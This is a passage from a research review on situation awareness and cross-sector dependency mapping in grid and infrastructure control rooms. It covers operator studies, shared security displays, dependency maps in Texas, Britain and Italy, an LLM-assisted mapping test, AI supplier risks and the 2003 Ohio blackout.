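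AEMO's operators often dealt with outside organisations by telephone, which divided their attention between the calls and the screens. Goodwin and colleagues therefore left external partners out of their analysis of collaboration and concentrated on people in the room and on shared screens. They included calls in their analysis of where operators looked during important events, but gaze data cannot show what an operator learned from a caller.

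This gap matters a great deal for awareness of other sectors. The applications in the study mostly cover the grid and the electricity market, with some information on weather and fires. A water company's warning that a reservoir is emptying would probably reach the operators by telephone, perhaps while they were switching windows every 11 seconds. The study shows that the caller would have to compete for their attention, but it cannot show whether they would take in the warning, act on it or tell anyone else.

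Even a warning that operators took in could get lost at a shift change, because they often relied on informal spoken summaries and their own notes. If a water company called at noon to say its reservoir would last until six, and the shift changed at two, the new operator would know only if the old one remembered to mention it.

The Monash team observed only electricity operations at AEMO, which also manages the gas transmission network in Victoria. AEMO would be a good place to study this further because researchers could ask its electricity operators about the gas supply to power stations and check the answers with colleagues who manage the gas network.

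Goodwin and colleagues think their findings apply to control rooms in other sectors. They base this partly on a workshop with about 60 people at an Australian control-room conference, which included tables for gas, water, and fire and rescue. The participants had similar wishes for automating routine tasks and getting recommended actions. The workshop is reasonable evidence that control rooms in different sectors have similar problems, but it provides little information about how well one control room understands another.

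### Seven pain points

The researchers identified seven problems, which they call pain points, and made ten recommendations plus an interim one. Three or four AEMO staff then helped rate how urgent and feasible each recommendation was. The table pairs each problem with one recommendation that addresses it.

| Pain point | Recommendation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences vary with role, experience and shift | Preset screen layouts that operators can adapt | Low to medium |
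| Applications look inconsistent | Common colours and visual standards | Low to medium |
| Operators switch often and use different layouts | One workspace for each type of task | Medium |
| Decisions need too much manual work | Software that opens the right procedure and explains its choice | High |
| Few fast digital tools for sharing awareness | A shared notepad for events and handovers | Low to medium |
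| Systems are disconnected | One page per event, with what happened, what it affects and what to do next | Medium |
| Training differs from the live room | A closer copy of the live room, with a library of past events | High |

Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the shared notepad could include telephone calls. This tool would do the most to preserve a warning from another sector, but it received one of the lower priorities. The page for each event could also help, because its list of affected equipment could include a pumping station if the grid operator had that information. The researchers also suggest adding market constraints, natural hazards, procedures and voltage problems to the grid diagram, but none of these additions would show the condition of infrastructure in another sector.

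At the workshop, AEMO staff were interested in using AI for particular jobs, such as preparing handovers, filtering alarms and finding procedures, with people making the final decisions. The researchers add that every AI suggestion should come with a short explanation that operators can understand. They have not yet compared operators' performance with and without the proposed tools.

### Questions during simulator training

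A team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States came closer to testing what operators know. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training for operators from four electricity companies in the laboratory's simulated control room. As in the probe methods described earlier, a trainer asked questions during the simulation, covering perception, comprehension and projection, and rated each answer from 1 (incomplete awareness) to 5 (complete awareness).

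A trainer's scoring of operators' answers can expose a confident mistake that a self-rating would miss, but the score still depends on the trainer's judgement and choice of questions. For one question, operators had to predict how the arming levels of a remedial action scheme (how much it stood ready to disconnect) would change during the day. This tests whether people can anticipate ordinary automation. A version for several sectors would also test whether operators know what the disconnected circuits supply.

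The team found that questions about awareness missed part of how operators think, because operators moved quickly from what was happening to what they would do about it. One said that "shedding load to stabilize is critical to do initially". Another could restore supply alone but expected a line from Bonneville, a neighbouring power organisation, to speed up the work. These are only examples, but they fit Anderson and colleagues' earlier report that operators regard customer load as a tool. They also suggest that a dependency display should be tied to a choice. A message such as "Restore this substation within 2 hours or lose the power plant" may be more useful to operators than a diagram of everything connected to the substation.

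Alarms were a problem here too, and rotating between workstations made them harder to manage. Fallon lists uniform terminology and help files linked to each alarm as possible remedies.

In its current work, the laboratory plans to teach operators critical thinking in a course that could take 12 hours. Researchers will record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence. They will calculate two scores:

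content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

order accuracy = L / K

TP and K each equal the number of steps the two sequences have in common. FP is the number of extra steps the operator took, and FN is the number of steps the operator missed. L is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences.

Suppose the ideal sequence is the alarm list, the grid diagram, the generation display and the voltage display. An operator opens the alarm list, the generation display, the grid diagram and a weather map. Three steps match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3/5. Of the three matching steps, at most two are in the ideal order, so order accuracy is 2/3.

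Such logs are more objective than a rating, but the score depends on what the trainer who wrote the ideal sequence included in it. An operator who opens all four displays in the right order and then checks the water company's reservoir scores 0.8 for content accuracy, while one who opens the same displays but never thinks of the reservoir scores 1. Trainers who want to reward attention to other sectors would have to include such checks in the ideal sequence.

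### A shared display for ports, hospitals and power plants

PRAETORIAN, a research project funded by the European Union, built software for several infrastructures to use together. The software collects alerts from sources such as cameras, drone detectors and computer networks, then uses digital twins, software models of the sites, to connect the alerts and predict cascades. It also recommends a joint response. The intended users are security managers facing deliberate attacks, who may have little to do with running the equipment, so the results are only indirect evidence about grid or water operators who supervise automation.

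*A human factor–centric validation of a security management system* (Piekert, Stelkens-Kobsch and colleagues, 2025) reports four exercises with a total of 24 staff from two ports, two airports, two hospitals, a power plant, a hydropower plant, a laboratory and three first-responder organisations. Each group had its own scenario.

| Participants | Attack | Effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Attackers take control of a hydropower plant's turbines | Flooding and power cuts threaten a hospital |
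| 8 | Drones and cyberattacks hit a port and a power plant | A hospital without electricity is overloaded, and smoke disrupts an airport |
| 6 | A bomb explodes beside a port's fuel tanks | Casualties overwhelm a hospital, and an airport shuts down |
| 5 | Thieves steal a dangerous sample from a laboratory | They try to attack an airport in another country |

Two details are particularly relevant to dependency maps. In the attack on the port and power plant, a fire had disabled the hospital's backup power a few days earlier. A map that still listed the backup would overstate how long the hospital could run after losing its main supply. In the laboratory scenario, the authorities in the first country received an alert, but the information did not cross the border.

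The exercises took place online, and each lasted a working day. After a morning introduction, the organisers narrated the attack step by step. They asked participants how they would respond using their existing systems, demonstrated the new tools and collected opinions. Participants could try the tools on their own screens, but the developers usually demonstrated them.

Afterwards, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shortens some of the 31 statements about the system as a whole.

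| Statement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| It should warn when sensors or modules are unavailable | 4.46 | 0.51 |
| It helps to give a complete picture | 4.25 | 0.61 |
| It will improve my situation awareness | 4.13 | 0.45 |
| It needs improvement | 4.13 | 0.68 |
| It gives helpful decision support | 4.04 | 0.62 |
| I would trust its information | 3.96 | 0.46 |
| It displays too much information | 3.13 | 0.95 |
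| It is intuitive to use | 2.83 | 1.05 |
| Its interfaces for sharing data with outsiders are easy to use | 2.79 | 1.02 |
| It would fit easily into my current work | 2.71 | 0.95 |

The participants liked the idea much more than the software. The mean score on a standard usability questionnaire was 53 out of 100, and the averages for the four groups ranged from 42.5 to 64.6. Piekert and colleagues call this low but not yet unacceptable, and point out that the software was unfinished and that nobody had received training before the exercise day. In the debriefings, participants praised the information about cascades and about attacks at other sites, but suggested filters to reduce how much appeared on the screen.

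Participants agreed most strongly that they wanted warnings about unavailable sensors and modules. This finding supports the case for the heartbeats and data-quality flags described earlier.

### How far to trust the ratings

With 24 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the average rating is about 2.7 to 3.5 for "too much information" and about 2.3 to 3.1 for fitting easily into current work. Both intervals include 3, the neutral answer. The interval for better situation awareness is about 3.9 to 4.3, so the participants clearly expected an improvement.

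The ratings record what participants expected after watching a demonstration for an afternoon. Nobody tested whether their picture of the attack was accurate, so the ratings share SART's main weakness. No control group worked through the same attack without the software. The predicted cascades were also part of the script, and the outlines of the four scenarios contain no false prediction, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would react to one.

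The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise, because participants already knew their own procedures. A port's security manager can judge well whether a program fits into the working day, but can only guess how much it would help during an attack. Some participants were still poor judges of particular tools, since one lacked the computing knowledge to assess the cybersecurity tool and others had no responsibility for warning the public. A strike kept some people away from the second exercise, so they watched a recording.

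The project's own pass mark was also easy to reach. A favourable statement passed with an average of 3, which means participants neither agreed nor disagreed, and "user-friendly" passed with exactly 3.00.

### Objections to sharing one display

The idea of a shared display is older than PRAETORIAN. *Nationwide critical infrastructure monitoring using a common operating picture framework* (Puuska, Rummukainen and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that combines several infrastructures and their dependencies in a common operating picture, a display that gives several organisations the same view of a situation. The PRAETORIAN participants raised objections that apply to any such system.

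**Secrecy.** Participants doubted that companies would share their data, and worried about conflicts with data protection law and with their own confidentiality rules. In two of the scenarios, attackers used sensitive information that had leaked onto social media, which gives these concerns some support. Even if organisations shared only the hours of service left, the minimum suggested earlier, an attacker who saw the figures would learn which hospital has no backup power. Organisations could limit the risk by showing each figure only to the control rooms that need it.

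Several participants were not allowed to warn the public because that job belongs to other authorities. Some also wanted messages to go through a central contact point rather than directly between infrastructures. This would give everyone the same version of events, but it would add a step when time is short. Piekert and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance who makes decisions and whether higher authorities must approve them. For a grid operator, the agreement would have to cover what to do when protecting a hospital run by another organisation means overloading a line.

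Collecting so much sensitive data in one shared system makes it an attractive target. If every organisation relied on it, one attack or software fault could remove everyone's view of the others at once. A wrong entry could be worse than a failure, because all the organisations would see the same mistake and might take their agreement as confirmation. None of the four scenario outlines includes a failure of the shared system. Organisations that adopt one should probably keep a recent local copy of the dependencies and a list of telephone numbers, and practise using them.

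Participants also mentioned the cost and the lack of common standards. Some thought standards would have to come first, while others thought a shared system could help create them.

### Tests with several organisations

Other exercises have brought organisations together rather than focusing on one control room. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) led a trial in The Hague that took the form of a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their decisions while the real equipment keeps running normally. In the scenario, a lock failed in extreme weather and water flooded much of the city centre. DRIVER+'s *Preparation phase in the Netherlands* explains that the flood also caused a power cut and covered roads and railway infrastructure. According to DLR (2019), decision-makers from all levels of crisis management took part in several situation centres. They tried new tools alongside their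 existing procedures. One of the tools, listed in Critical Communications Review's *DRIVER trial in The Hague*, displayed cascading effects on utility networks.

Large disasters also damage the systems meant to supply the common operating picture. *Information Sharing and Situational Awareness* examines Cascadia Rising, an American disaster exercise held in June 2016. It describes how essential information can stay incomplete, unverified and changeable for days or weeks after a catastrophe, which distorts that picture. A display for such events would have to show which reports are confirmed so that operators could tell rumours from measurements.

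In March 2024, staff from electricity, telecommunications and finance companies, including Southern California Edison, AT&T and Mastercard, practised with the US government for a major cyberattack. Axios' *Major companies put U.S. cyber defenses to the test in simulated attack* (2024) calls it the first known exercise to combine all of these groups. Similar exercises had usually stayed within one industry. If so, many operators may never have practised responding to a cascading failure with their counterparts in other industries.

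Piekert and colleagues recommend realistic simulations that record response times. These would be better than relying on opinions, but speed is not enough, since quick first actions did not predict success in the formaldehyde plant. Organisers could also measure accuracy with little extra effort, because whoever writes the script knows the true state of every site. At set times, each organisation could write down how long it thinks the others can keep running. If the power company writes "24 hours" for a hospital whose generator is broken, the organisers have found a dangerous false belief that a rating might miss. They could also note when each organisation learned the truth, and whether it came from the display or a telephone call.

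Measuring the effect of a shared display would require some groups to work without it. PRAETORIAN ran each scenario once with a different group, so its results cannot separate the effect of the scenario from that of the people. An exercise with two scenarios and several groups could have half the groups use the display in the first scenario and their normal tools in the second, while the other half do the reverse. As in the simulator experiment proposed earlier, some runs should include a wrong prediction or the loss of the display.

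## Dependency maps in use: how they are built and checked

PRAETORIAN's exercises used scripted cascades, but a display for daily use needs a map of real dependencies. Its developers can ask infrastructure owners about these dependencies, infer them from locations and engineering rules, or measure them from data traffic and past outages. Each method misses links that another might find.

### Three ways to find a link

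Owners know about dependencies that an outsider can't see, such as a contract with a repair firm or a valve that somebody has to open by hand. Britain's Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo), which models how flood damage spreads between power, water and telecommunications, began with owners' records. According to the National Digital Twin programme's *CReDo Technical Report 4* (2022), each site's record could list the sites it was "supplied by" and those it "supplies to", and software turned these entries into arrows between sites. If both fields were blank, the software treated the site as having no connections, even if its record was incomplete.

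Owners can also overlook dependencies outside their own experience. *Enhanced Crisis-Preparation of Critical Infrastructures through a Participatory Qualitative-Quantitative Interdependency Analysis Approach* (Dierich, Tzavella et al., 2019) describes a German project that held 18 long interviews and six workshops with infrastructure operators, officials and emergency services. The researchers then placed Cologne's roads, railways, fuel stations and electrical equipment on a map of an extreme flood. The map revealed links the participants had not identified. For example, roads and railways share bridges, which can also carry water, gas and data lines.

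The flood map also made some of the participants' general statements more precise. Everyone knew that traffic would delay repair crews. The researchers identified the transformers that a flood would disable, so they could work out which traffic lights and junctions would be worst affected and which roads would probably cause less trouble than the interviews had suggested.

Inferring links from location can also introduce errors. For example, an analyst might assume that every pumping station gets its power from the nearest substation. If a station 300 metres from one substation actually gets its power from another 2 kilometres away, the map will show a false link and omit the real one. Location also reveals little about contracts, software or data connections.

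Measuring dependencies works best in computer networks. Each request to a cloud service can carry an identifier that every program along the way writes in its log, so engineers can reconstruct which programs rely on which. Power and water carry no such identifier, so analysts have to look for services that repeatedly fail together.

If a pumping station stopped within minutes of all four outages at a substation in the past ten years, it very likely depends on that substation. But if a reliable generator kept the station running, the outage records show no link. A storm that cuts the power and breaks a water main can also make the records show a link that doesn't exist. Traffic logs can miss dependencies too, because a backup server that nobody used during the recording won't appear in them.

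Checking every possible link by hand is rarely practical. Dierich and colleagues found roughly 200 elements in each area, or about 39,800 possible one-way links (200 × 199). They therefore grouped the elements into 15 factors, such as water distribution and public telecommunications, which reduced the number of one-way links to 210. Workshop participants rated how strongly a serious disturbance of one factor would affect another, from 0 (little or no effect) to 3 (an effect larger than the disturbance itself).

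Adding up a factor's ratings in each direction shows how much it disturbs the others and how easily they disturb it. Factors with high totals in both directions deserve a closer look. The method can show that a city's water supply is sensitive to power cuts, but it can't show which substation feeds which pump.

### Four maps, mostly for planning

| Map | Sectors | How current it is | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
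| Texas electricity supply chain map | Electricity, gas, water, roads | Most data twice a year, weather and roads continuously | Emergencies and planning |
| Map View, by Idaho National Laboratory | 16 sectors across the United States | Grows as field staff and other databases add records | Planning and incident analysis |
| Italian decision-support panel | Electricity, gas, telecommunications, roads | Can take sensor data | Demonstrated on a flood scenario |
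| CReDo and its successor, CReDO+ | Electricity, gas, water, telecommunications | No live data in October 2026 | Planning |

The Italian design is the closest to a live display, but its published results come from a scenario. Texas officials can use their map during an emergency, although only its weather and road data are live.

### Matching gas sites to power lines

Texas lawmakers ordered a map of the state's critical resources after the 2021 winter storm, when gas and electricity failures made each other worse. The map had more than 65,000 facilities at its launch in 2022, according to FOX 7 Austin's *PUC creates map of Texas critical resources to prevent major power outages*. It includes power plants, substations, gas wells, pipelines and compressor stations, with 24-hour emergency contacts. In 2023 the state added roads and water and wastewater plants.

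The Texas Electricity Supply Chain Security and Mapping Committee (2025), made up of the heads of four state agencies and of the grid operator ERCOT, updates the map by 1 June for the hurricane season and by 1 December for winter storms. It still has difficulty finding the local power line that serves each gas site, because the gas company knows the site while the electricity company knows the line.

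A premise identifier, a code for the place where a customer receives electricity, links the two companies' records. Gas operators must give this code to their electricity company and to the state's oil and gas regulator. The committee then sends lists of codes to the electricity companies, which send back data on the lines. If a code is wrong, the electricity company looks for other information that could identify the right one, and the gas operator submits a correction.

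This is better than relying on one owner's word because a mismatch exposes an error, but it can't reveal a site that nobody has registered. State rules reduce that risk by listing the types of site that count as critical, including processing plants, pipelines with their compressor stations, and wells that produce more than 250,000 cubic feet (about 7,000 cubic metres) of gas a day.

So many gas sites registered after the storm that electricity companies worried they would have too few circuits left to switch off in turn. In January 2022, the state utility commission's staff suggested ranking the sites in tiers. The top tier includes pipelines that directly supply power plants, and the bottom tier includes the smallest wells. Electricity companies still decide how to rank the critical sites on their own systems.

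The map doesn't show breaker positions, gas pressures or tank levels. An electricity company that signs a confidentiality agreement can view critical gas facilities only in its own service area, and a gas operator can view only its own facilities. In the earlier example, where disconnecting a substation stopped a gas compressor, the electricity company could find the compressor on the map. If the power plant at the other end of the pipeline were in another company's area, the electricity company could not follow the pipeline there and would have to ask someone with wider access.

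### Uneven records in a national map

Idaho National Laboratory built Map View for the US Department of Homeland Security. Its most trusted records come from federal advisers who visit sites, interview staff and check locations, according to Edsall and Hembree's *Geovisualization applications to examine and explore high-density and hierarchical critical infrastructure data*. Other databases bring the total to hundreds of thousands of points.

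Some officials counted facilities differently or were more diligent than others, so a dense cluster on the map may reflect either a lot of infrastructure or a thorough official. The same problem affects comparisons between sectors, because officials in one area may report a type of facility as critical when those in another don't. An analyst who used the map to decide where to send help after a hurricane could overlook a poorly recorded county.

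Map View mainly shows where facilities are. Idaho National Laboratory's separate dependency tool, *All Hazards Analysis*, represents infrastructure as nodes and dependencies as links. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), the tool combines failure rules, a model of events over time and a search along the links to predict how a disruption spreads. Users see the result on a map and a linked diagram, along with possible recovery scenarios.

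Idaho National Laboratory's software record, *All Hazards Analysis Core*, lists uses for the tool from prevention to response and recovery. These are the developer's own descriptions, and a comparison of the tool's predictions with real outages would be much stronger evidence. In *Challenges in constructing data sets for geographically informed infrastructure resilience analysis*, Edsall, a researcher at the laboratory, counts cascades among the more challenging risks to model.

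### From a map to an emergency panel

The Italian case goes further by using dependencies to produce instructions. *Enhancing Decision Support with Interdependency Modeling* (Masucci, Palazzo and colleagues, 2016) models the power, gas, telecommunications and road networks in an area south of Rome. Its simulator, CISIApro, gives every item an operative level between 0 and 1, based on the supplies and faults that reach it.

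In the test scenario, water from a dam floods the town of Priverno and reduces its operative level to 0.35. The operative level of four roads falls to 0.5, and the disruption spreads to a main substation. A panel in the emergency control room lists the infrastructure to watch, suggests which civil protection district should respond and estimates when help will arrive. A second program uses the same predictions to reschedule five electricity sources over 24 hours.

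The panel estimates arrival times with the formula

t = d(2 − L)

where d is the distance and L is the operative level of the road. At L = 0.5, a journey takes 1.5 times as long as usual. But a road that has stopped working altogether, with L = 0, only doubles the time. If the road is under two metres of water, the crew won't arrive at all. An operator who sees only the estimated time could send help from the wrong district, even though the map correctly shows that the flood has damaged the road.

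Emergency staff and electricity operators helped validate the results. Their judgement helps identify implausible cascades, but a flood scenario cannot establish how often the simulator would be right in real floods.

### Planning for floods and heat

CReDo's first phase, from April 2021 to March 2022, used data from UK Power Networks, Anglian Water and the telecommunications group BT. The team planned four levels of detail, from simple connections to physical models that change over time. Because of missing data and a short schedule, it built only the simplest level and tested it on part of a British town.

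The original plan was to mark a site as failed if it no longer had a route to any supply. But the records did not consistently identify the supplies, so the software marked every site downstream of a flooded one instead. A pump with two separate power feeds would count as affected even if only one feed flooded. Planners may accept this error because it makes them more cautious, but in a control room it would cause false warnings.

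The project also needed information such as how deep water has to be before a substation fails. Researchers interviewed experienced staff and turned their answers into probabilities. According to UK Power Networks' *SIF Discovery Round 2 Close Down Report Document* (2025), the resulting models were useful but took too much time and specialist skill to produce on a large scale. The company and its partners are therefore developing a questionnaire-style tool that engineers can use themselves.

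CMCL's *CReDo phase 2* reports that the second phase added health service sites. The current version, CReDO+, concentrates on electricity and gas. Under the plan in *CReDO+ Beta* (Daniel, 2025), Anglian Water, Thames Water and BT join only with the third release. The project is starting with fewer sectors as it grows from part of a town to much larger networks.

CReDO+ can simulate a one-in-100-year flood or four days above 35°C, and its developers are adding partial failures. DAFNI's *CReDO+*, a page from the computing platform that hosts the system, mentions that sensors already fitted to equipment could supply live data in a later project. The Digital Twin Hub lists near real-time operations among the hoped-for benefits. Daniel reports that users currently want help with high-level planning decisions, which don't require live data.

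### How to score a map

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a dependency map. Precision is the share of its links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that it contains:

precision = real links on the map / all links on the map

recall = real links on the map / all real links

Suppose a regional map has 100 links, 90 of them real, and the region has 150 real links. The map's precision is 90% (90 of 100) and its recall is 60% (90 of 150). A mapmaker could raise recall to 100% by connecting everything to everything, but precision would then be so low that the map would be useless.

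Precision is fairly easy to estimate. Inspectors can pick 50 links at random, visit both ends and count how many are real. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on links that nobody has recorded, so there is no list to sample from.

Past outages help less than one might expect. If a supply fails on average once in 20 years, the chance that a five-year record contains at least one failure is

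1 − e^(−5/20) ≈ 22%

If a supply fails once in 20 years on average and a backup hides nine failures out of ten, the dependency causes a visible outage about once in 200 years. The chance of seeing one in five years is then about 2.5%. A map that agrees with five years of outages may therefore still lack many real links, especially links to reliable supplies, whose failure people would least expect.

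Comparing the links found by two methods gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose interviews find 60 real links, a location study finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The interviews found 30 of the location study's 50 links, or 60%. If they found the same share of all links, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two methods together found 80, so about 20 are still missing.

This estimate assumes that the methods find links independently. But both will probably find the obvious ones, such as a large power line to a water treatment plant, and both may miss a shared software supplier. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing links too low. Adding a third method that works differently, such as analyzing traffic logs, would help more than additional interviews.

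The companies can also test the map during planned maintenance. When a substation goes out of service for repairs, they can check whether the sites that lose their normal supply match those the map links to it. The grid company may keep some sites running through another line, so it would also need to record how it rerouted the power.

Even a precise recall figure can mislead, because recall counts every link equally. A map with 99 of 100 real links has a recall of 99%, but the missing link could be the one to the compressor with the shortest deadline.

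### Drafting links with language models

Much of the information needed to map dependencies is in manuals, equipment lists and engineering reports that few people have time to read. *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) tests a six-step method that uses language models to draft links from such documents.

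1. Software splits each document into short records, such as a paragraph or a table row, and numbers them.
2. Three language models separately list the components and then the dependencies between them. They must cite a record for every claim.
3. The system matches the models' terms to a standard vocabulary and checks whether the cited record supports each link and its direction.
4. It merges different names for the same component, relying more on equipment tags and serial numbers than on similar names. Then it attaches both ends of each link to the merged components.
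5. It combines duplicate links and keeps links that only one model found.
6. A person accepts, corrects or rejects the components and then the links. Only accepted links enter the final map.

The test used nine documents about gas, water and electricity systems, three of them synthetic. The researchers read the documents themselves and recorded 284 components and 102 links as a reference. The table shows how many of the models' links remained after each automatic step.

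| Stage | Links |
|---|---|
| Drafted by the three models | 3,215 |
| Judged to have support in the cited record | 1,504 |
| Both ends matched to a component | 403 |
| Passed the vocabulary and structure checks | 231 |
| Left after combining duplicates | 221 |

Three of the 221 links were exact repeats, which left 218 to score. Only one of these fully matched a link in the reference, giving a precision of 0.46% and a recall of 0.98%. If the type of relationship is ignored, four links connected the right components in the right direction. These scores are for the draft before human review.

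The scoring was strict, so the 217 other links are not all false. For example, "waste water treatment plant" did not match "wastewater treatment plant", and the researchers left ambiguous links out of the reference. But spelling explains only some of the mismatches. In 150 of the 215 drafted pairs, neither component matched the reference. Even among the 20 pairs where both components matched, 14 were not linked in the reference and two had the direction backwards.

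The models were much better at finding components. They found 197 of the 284 (69%), but they listed 2,692 names in total, nearly 14 for every match. Many of the extra names were parts the researchers had not listed separately, such as individual controllers and screens.

The models also rarely agreed. Only six of the 221 links had support from more than one model, so a majority vote would have removed almost all of them. Nurjahan and colleagues sensibly kept the rest for human review, but those links may still be wrong.

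The models were small by 2026 standards, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better. The small ones could run on a local computer, which keeps confidential documents inside the company. The researchers did not compare their method with a single model working alone or measure how much time human reviewers would save. The attached evidence should help, since reviewers can check a link by reading one paragraph instead of a whole manual. But correcting a draft this poor might take longer than making a new map.

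The result is also weak evidence about dependencies between sectors. Both ends of a link had to belong to the same project, and each project had one document, usually about a single system. A link from a gas company's compressor to an electricity company's substation could appear only if one document mentioned both. To find more such links, the method would need documents from both companies and a reliable way to match their names for the same connection, like the premise identifiers in Texas.

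### Who may see the map, and who must correct it

These maps could help attackers, so access to them is limited. State law prohibits public release of the Texas map and its data, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Texas Adopts First-Ever Electricity Supply Chain Map*. Dierich and colleagues altered some findings before publishing them, and Edsall and Hembree illustrated their tools with invented situations. This caution is reasonable, but it means outside researchers cannot check the real links. The restrictions also made formal user testing of Map View impractical.

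CReDO+ aims to show operators how failures in other companies' networks affect their own sites without revealing the details of those networks. According to DAFNI, an operator could learn that a cascade from another company's network caused a failure at its own site, without seeing the other company's equipment. But operators can't easily spot a mistake in a link they can't see. For example, they may know from experience that the other site has a second power supply but have no way of telling that the map leaves it out.

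Connected Places Catapult's *Unlocking climate resilience through connected digital twins* names data locked inside separate organisations as a main obstacle. Each company that joins CReDO+ signs one agreement with the host, DAFNI, so ten companies need ten agreements instead of the 45 they would need if every pair signed its own.

Companies may be more willing to talk than to hand over files. The German participants were sceptical at first because the interviews and workshops took so much time, but their attitude changed when they saw that they could discuss mutual weaknesses outside a formal exercise, many of them for the first time. Operators and emergency services discovered that they had conflicting or incomplete ideas about which services would be available in a crisis, and talking can correct dangerous beliefs like these even if nobody draws the map.

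A link between two companies can become outdated when either one changes something. To deal with this, Texas requires the gas operator to submit its details and the electricity company to check within ten days that they are complete. A complete form can still contain a wrong code, so the committee also matches the code to a power line.

A gas company's critical sites get priority for electricity, but those on the map must also prepare for extreme weather, and only sites that are not on it may apply for an exception. Some owners might therefore prefer to keep their sites off the map. The electricity company must tell the operator that critical status does not guarantee an uninterrupted supply. Agreements between other companies would need similar terms on who corrects an error and whether a figure such as "6 hours of battery" is a promise or an estimate. Without such terms, a company's lawyers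 may prefer that it share nothing.

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive makes some of this work compulsory. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify critical entities in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. Within nine months of receiving notice, each entity must assess its risks, including how far other sectors depend on its service and how far it depends on theirs. It must also take measures to keep its service running and normally report a significant disruption within 24 hours of learning of it.

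The Directive does not require a shared map of individual sites. Governments must make it easier for critical entities to exchange information, but the exchange is voluntary. An electricity company and a water company could both assess the link between them, reach different conclusions and never find out. They must repeat the assessment when circumstances require it, but otherwise only every four years, while Texas updates its map every six months.

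### AI suppliers and shared clouds

Most of the maps described here began with physical sites. An AI tool adds dependencies that have no obvious place on such a map, such as the company that supplies the model, the data centre that runs it and the connection to the control room. For a tool that forecasts electricity demand, the rule might be

forecast ← model × data centre × connection + manual method

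The multiplication signs mean "and", and the plus sign again means "or". The manual method belongs in the rule only if staff have kept in practice.

A water company might buy a different tool whose supplier rents servers in the same data centre. This dependency, like the satellite signal that several sectors share, would not appear in a list of direct suppliers, so a map would need at least one more layer to show it. Both suppliers might also build on the same language model, and a faulty update to it could cause errors in both tools' advice while every server keeps running. Mapmakers should therefore record which model and version each tool uses, as well as where the model runs.

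RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK AI Security Institute to address limited visibility of where infrastructure companies use AI and how much they depend on it. RAND Europe lists risks including reliance on a few suppliers, loss of staff skills and failures that spread between connected systems. The project is developing indicators of how much AI an organisation uses, what could make that use fragile, and how well prepared the organisation is for a failure. It draws mainly on evidence from energy and water, with some from food and telecommunications.

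American officials also lacked clear information about AI use in 2024. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) examined government reports on AI in energy, water and finance before a workshop with people from five sectors. The reports did not always make clear whether a system was generative AI or an older kind of machine learning, or whether companies were using it or only considering it. Nobody knew how many organisations in these sectors used AI. The researchers found no explicit example of generative AI in the systems that control physical equipment.

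Microsoft, which sells AI and cloud services, paid for the workshop, although the findings about poor visibility don't obviously serve its interests. AI use has grown greatly since 2024, so the lack of an example is no longer good evidence that control systems don't use generative AI. New York's order for regular AI reports and Connecticut's request for an investigation, both in autumn 2026, show that the wider problem remains.

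Companies already exchange warnings about cyberattacks through confidential centres for each sector. Crichton and colleagues found no equivalent for AI and recommended using the existing centres for AI security. They also suggested a single analysis centre covering all sectors. This would be especially useful when sectors share a supplier, because a water company that reports a faulty model only to other water companies does not warn the grid operator using the same model.

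Parts lists for software and hardware are a practical starting point for a dependency map. *Visualizing a Vulnerability* explains that Idaho's All Hazards Analysis uses such lists and records of flaws that attackers have exploited to document how someone might attack each piece of infrastructure. A similar entry for an AI tool could name the supplier, model version and data centre, and describe what staff do if the tool stops. The infrastructure company can describe the staff response itself, but it may need the supplier's help with the other details.

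European law won't necessarily make that help available. The Directive counts cloud and data centre providers as digital infrastructure but exempts them from the risk assessments and other duties it places on critical entities. A separate cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers them instead. An electricity company must still consider its dependence on a cloud provider in its own assessment, but it may know only what the provider chooses to disclose.

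## Case reports from power systems

Control rooms keep logs and record telephone calls, so investigators of large power failures can compare what happened on the grid with what operators knew at the time. Three blackouts and a series of data-centre disconnections are especially useful for this comparison. Investigation reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often a good display prevented one.

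### Ohio, August 2003: an hour and a half without alarms

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from northern Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) traces its start to FirstEnergy, the company that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, no further alarms appeared, and the system had no separate alarm to show that the program had failed.

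| Time | Grid and computers | FirstEnergy's operators |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit shuts down | Ask other plants to support the voltage |
| 14:14 | Alarm software stalls | Do not notice |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP, a neighbouring company, disconnects and reconnects | AEP calls at 14:32, but they see no sign of the event |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The alarm server fails, then its backup | Hear nothing from the IT staff, whom the computers have paged |
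| 15:05 | First major line touches a tree and disconnects | Do not notice |
| 15:32 | Second major line does the same | Receive calls about voltage spikes and assume the trouble is elsewhere |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP disconnects for good | One tells the IT staff at 15:42 that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing | The shift supervisor says they seem to be losing the system |
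| 16:06 | Sammis-Star, another major line, disconnects on overload | Can no longer stop the cascade |

Most of FirstEnergy's control system still worked. It collected valid readings and sent them to neighbouring organisations, which therefore knew things about FirstEnergy's grid that its own operators did not. The operators could have checked the readings screen by screen but had no reason to think they needed to.

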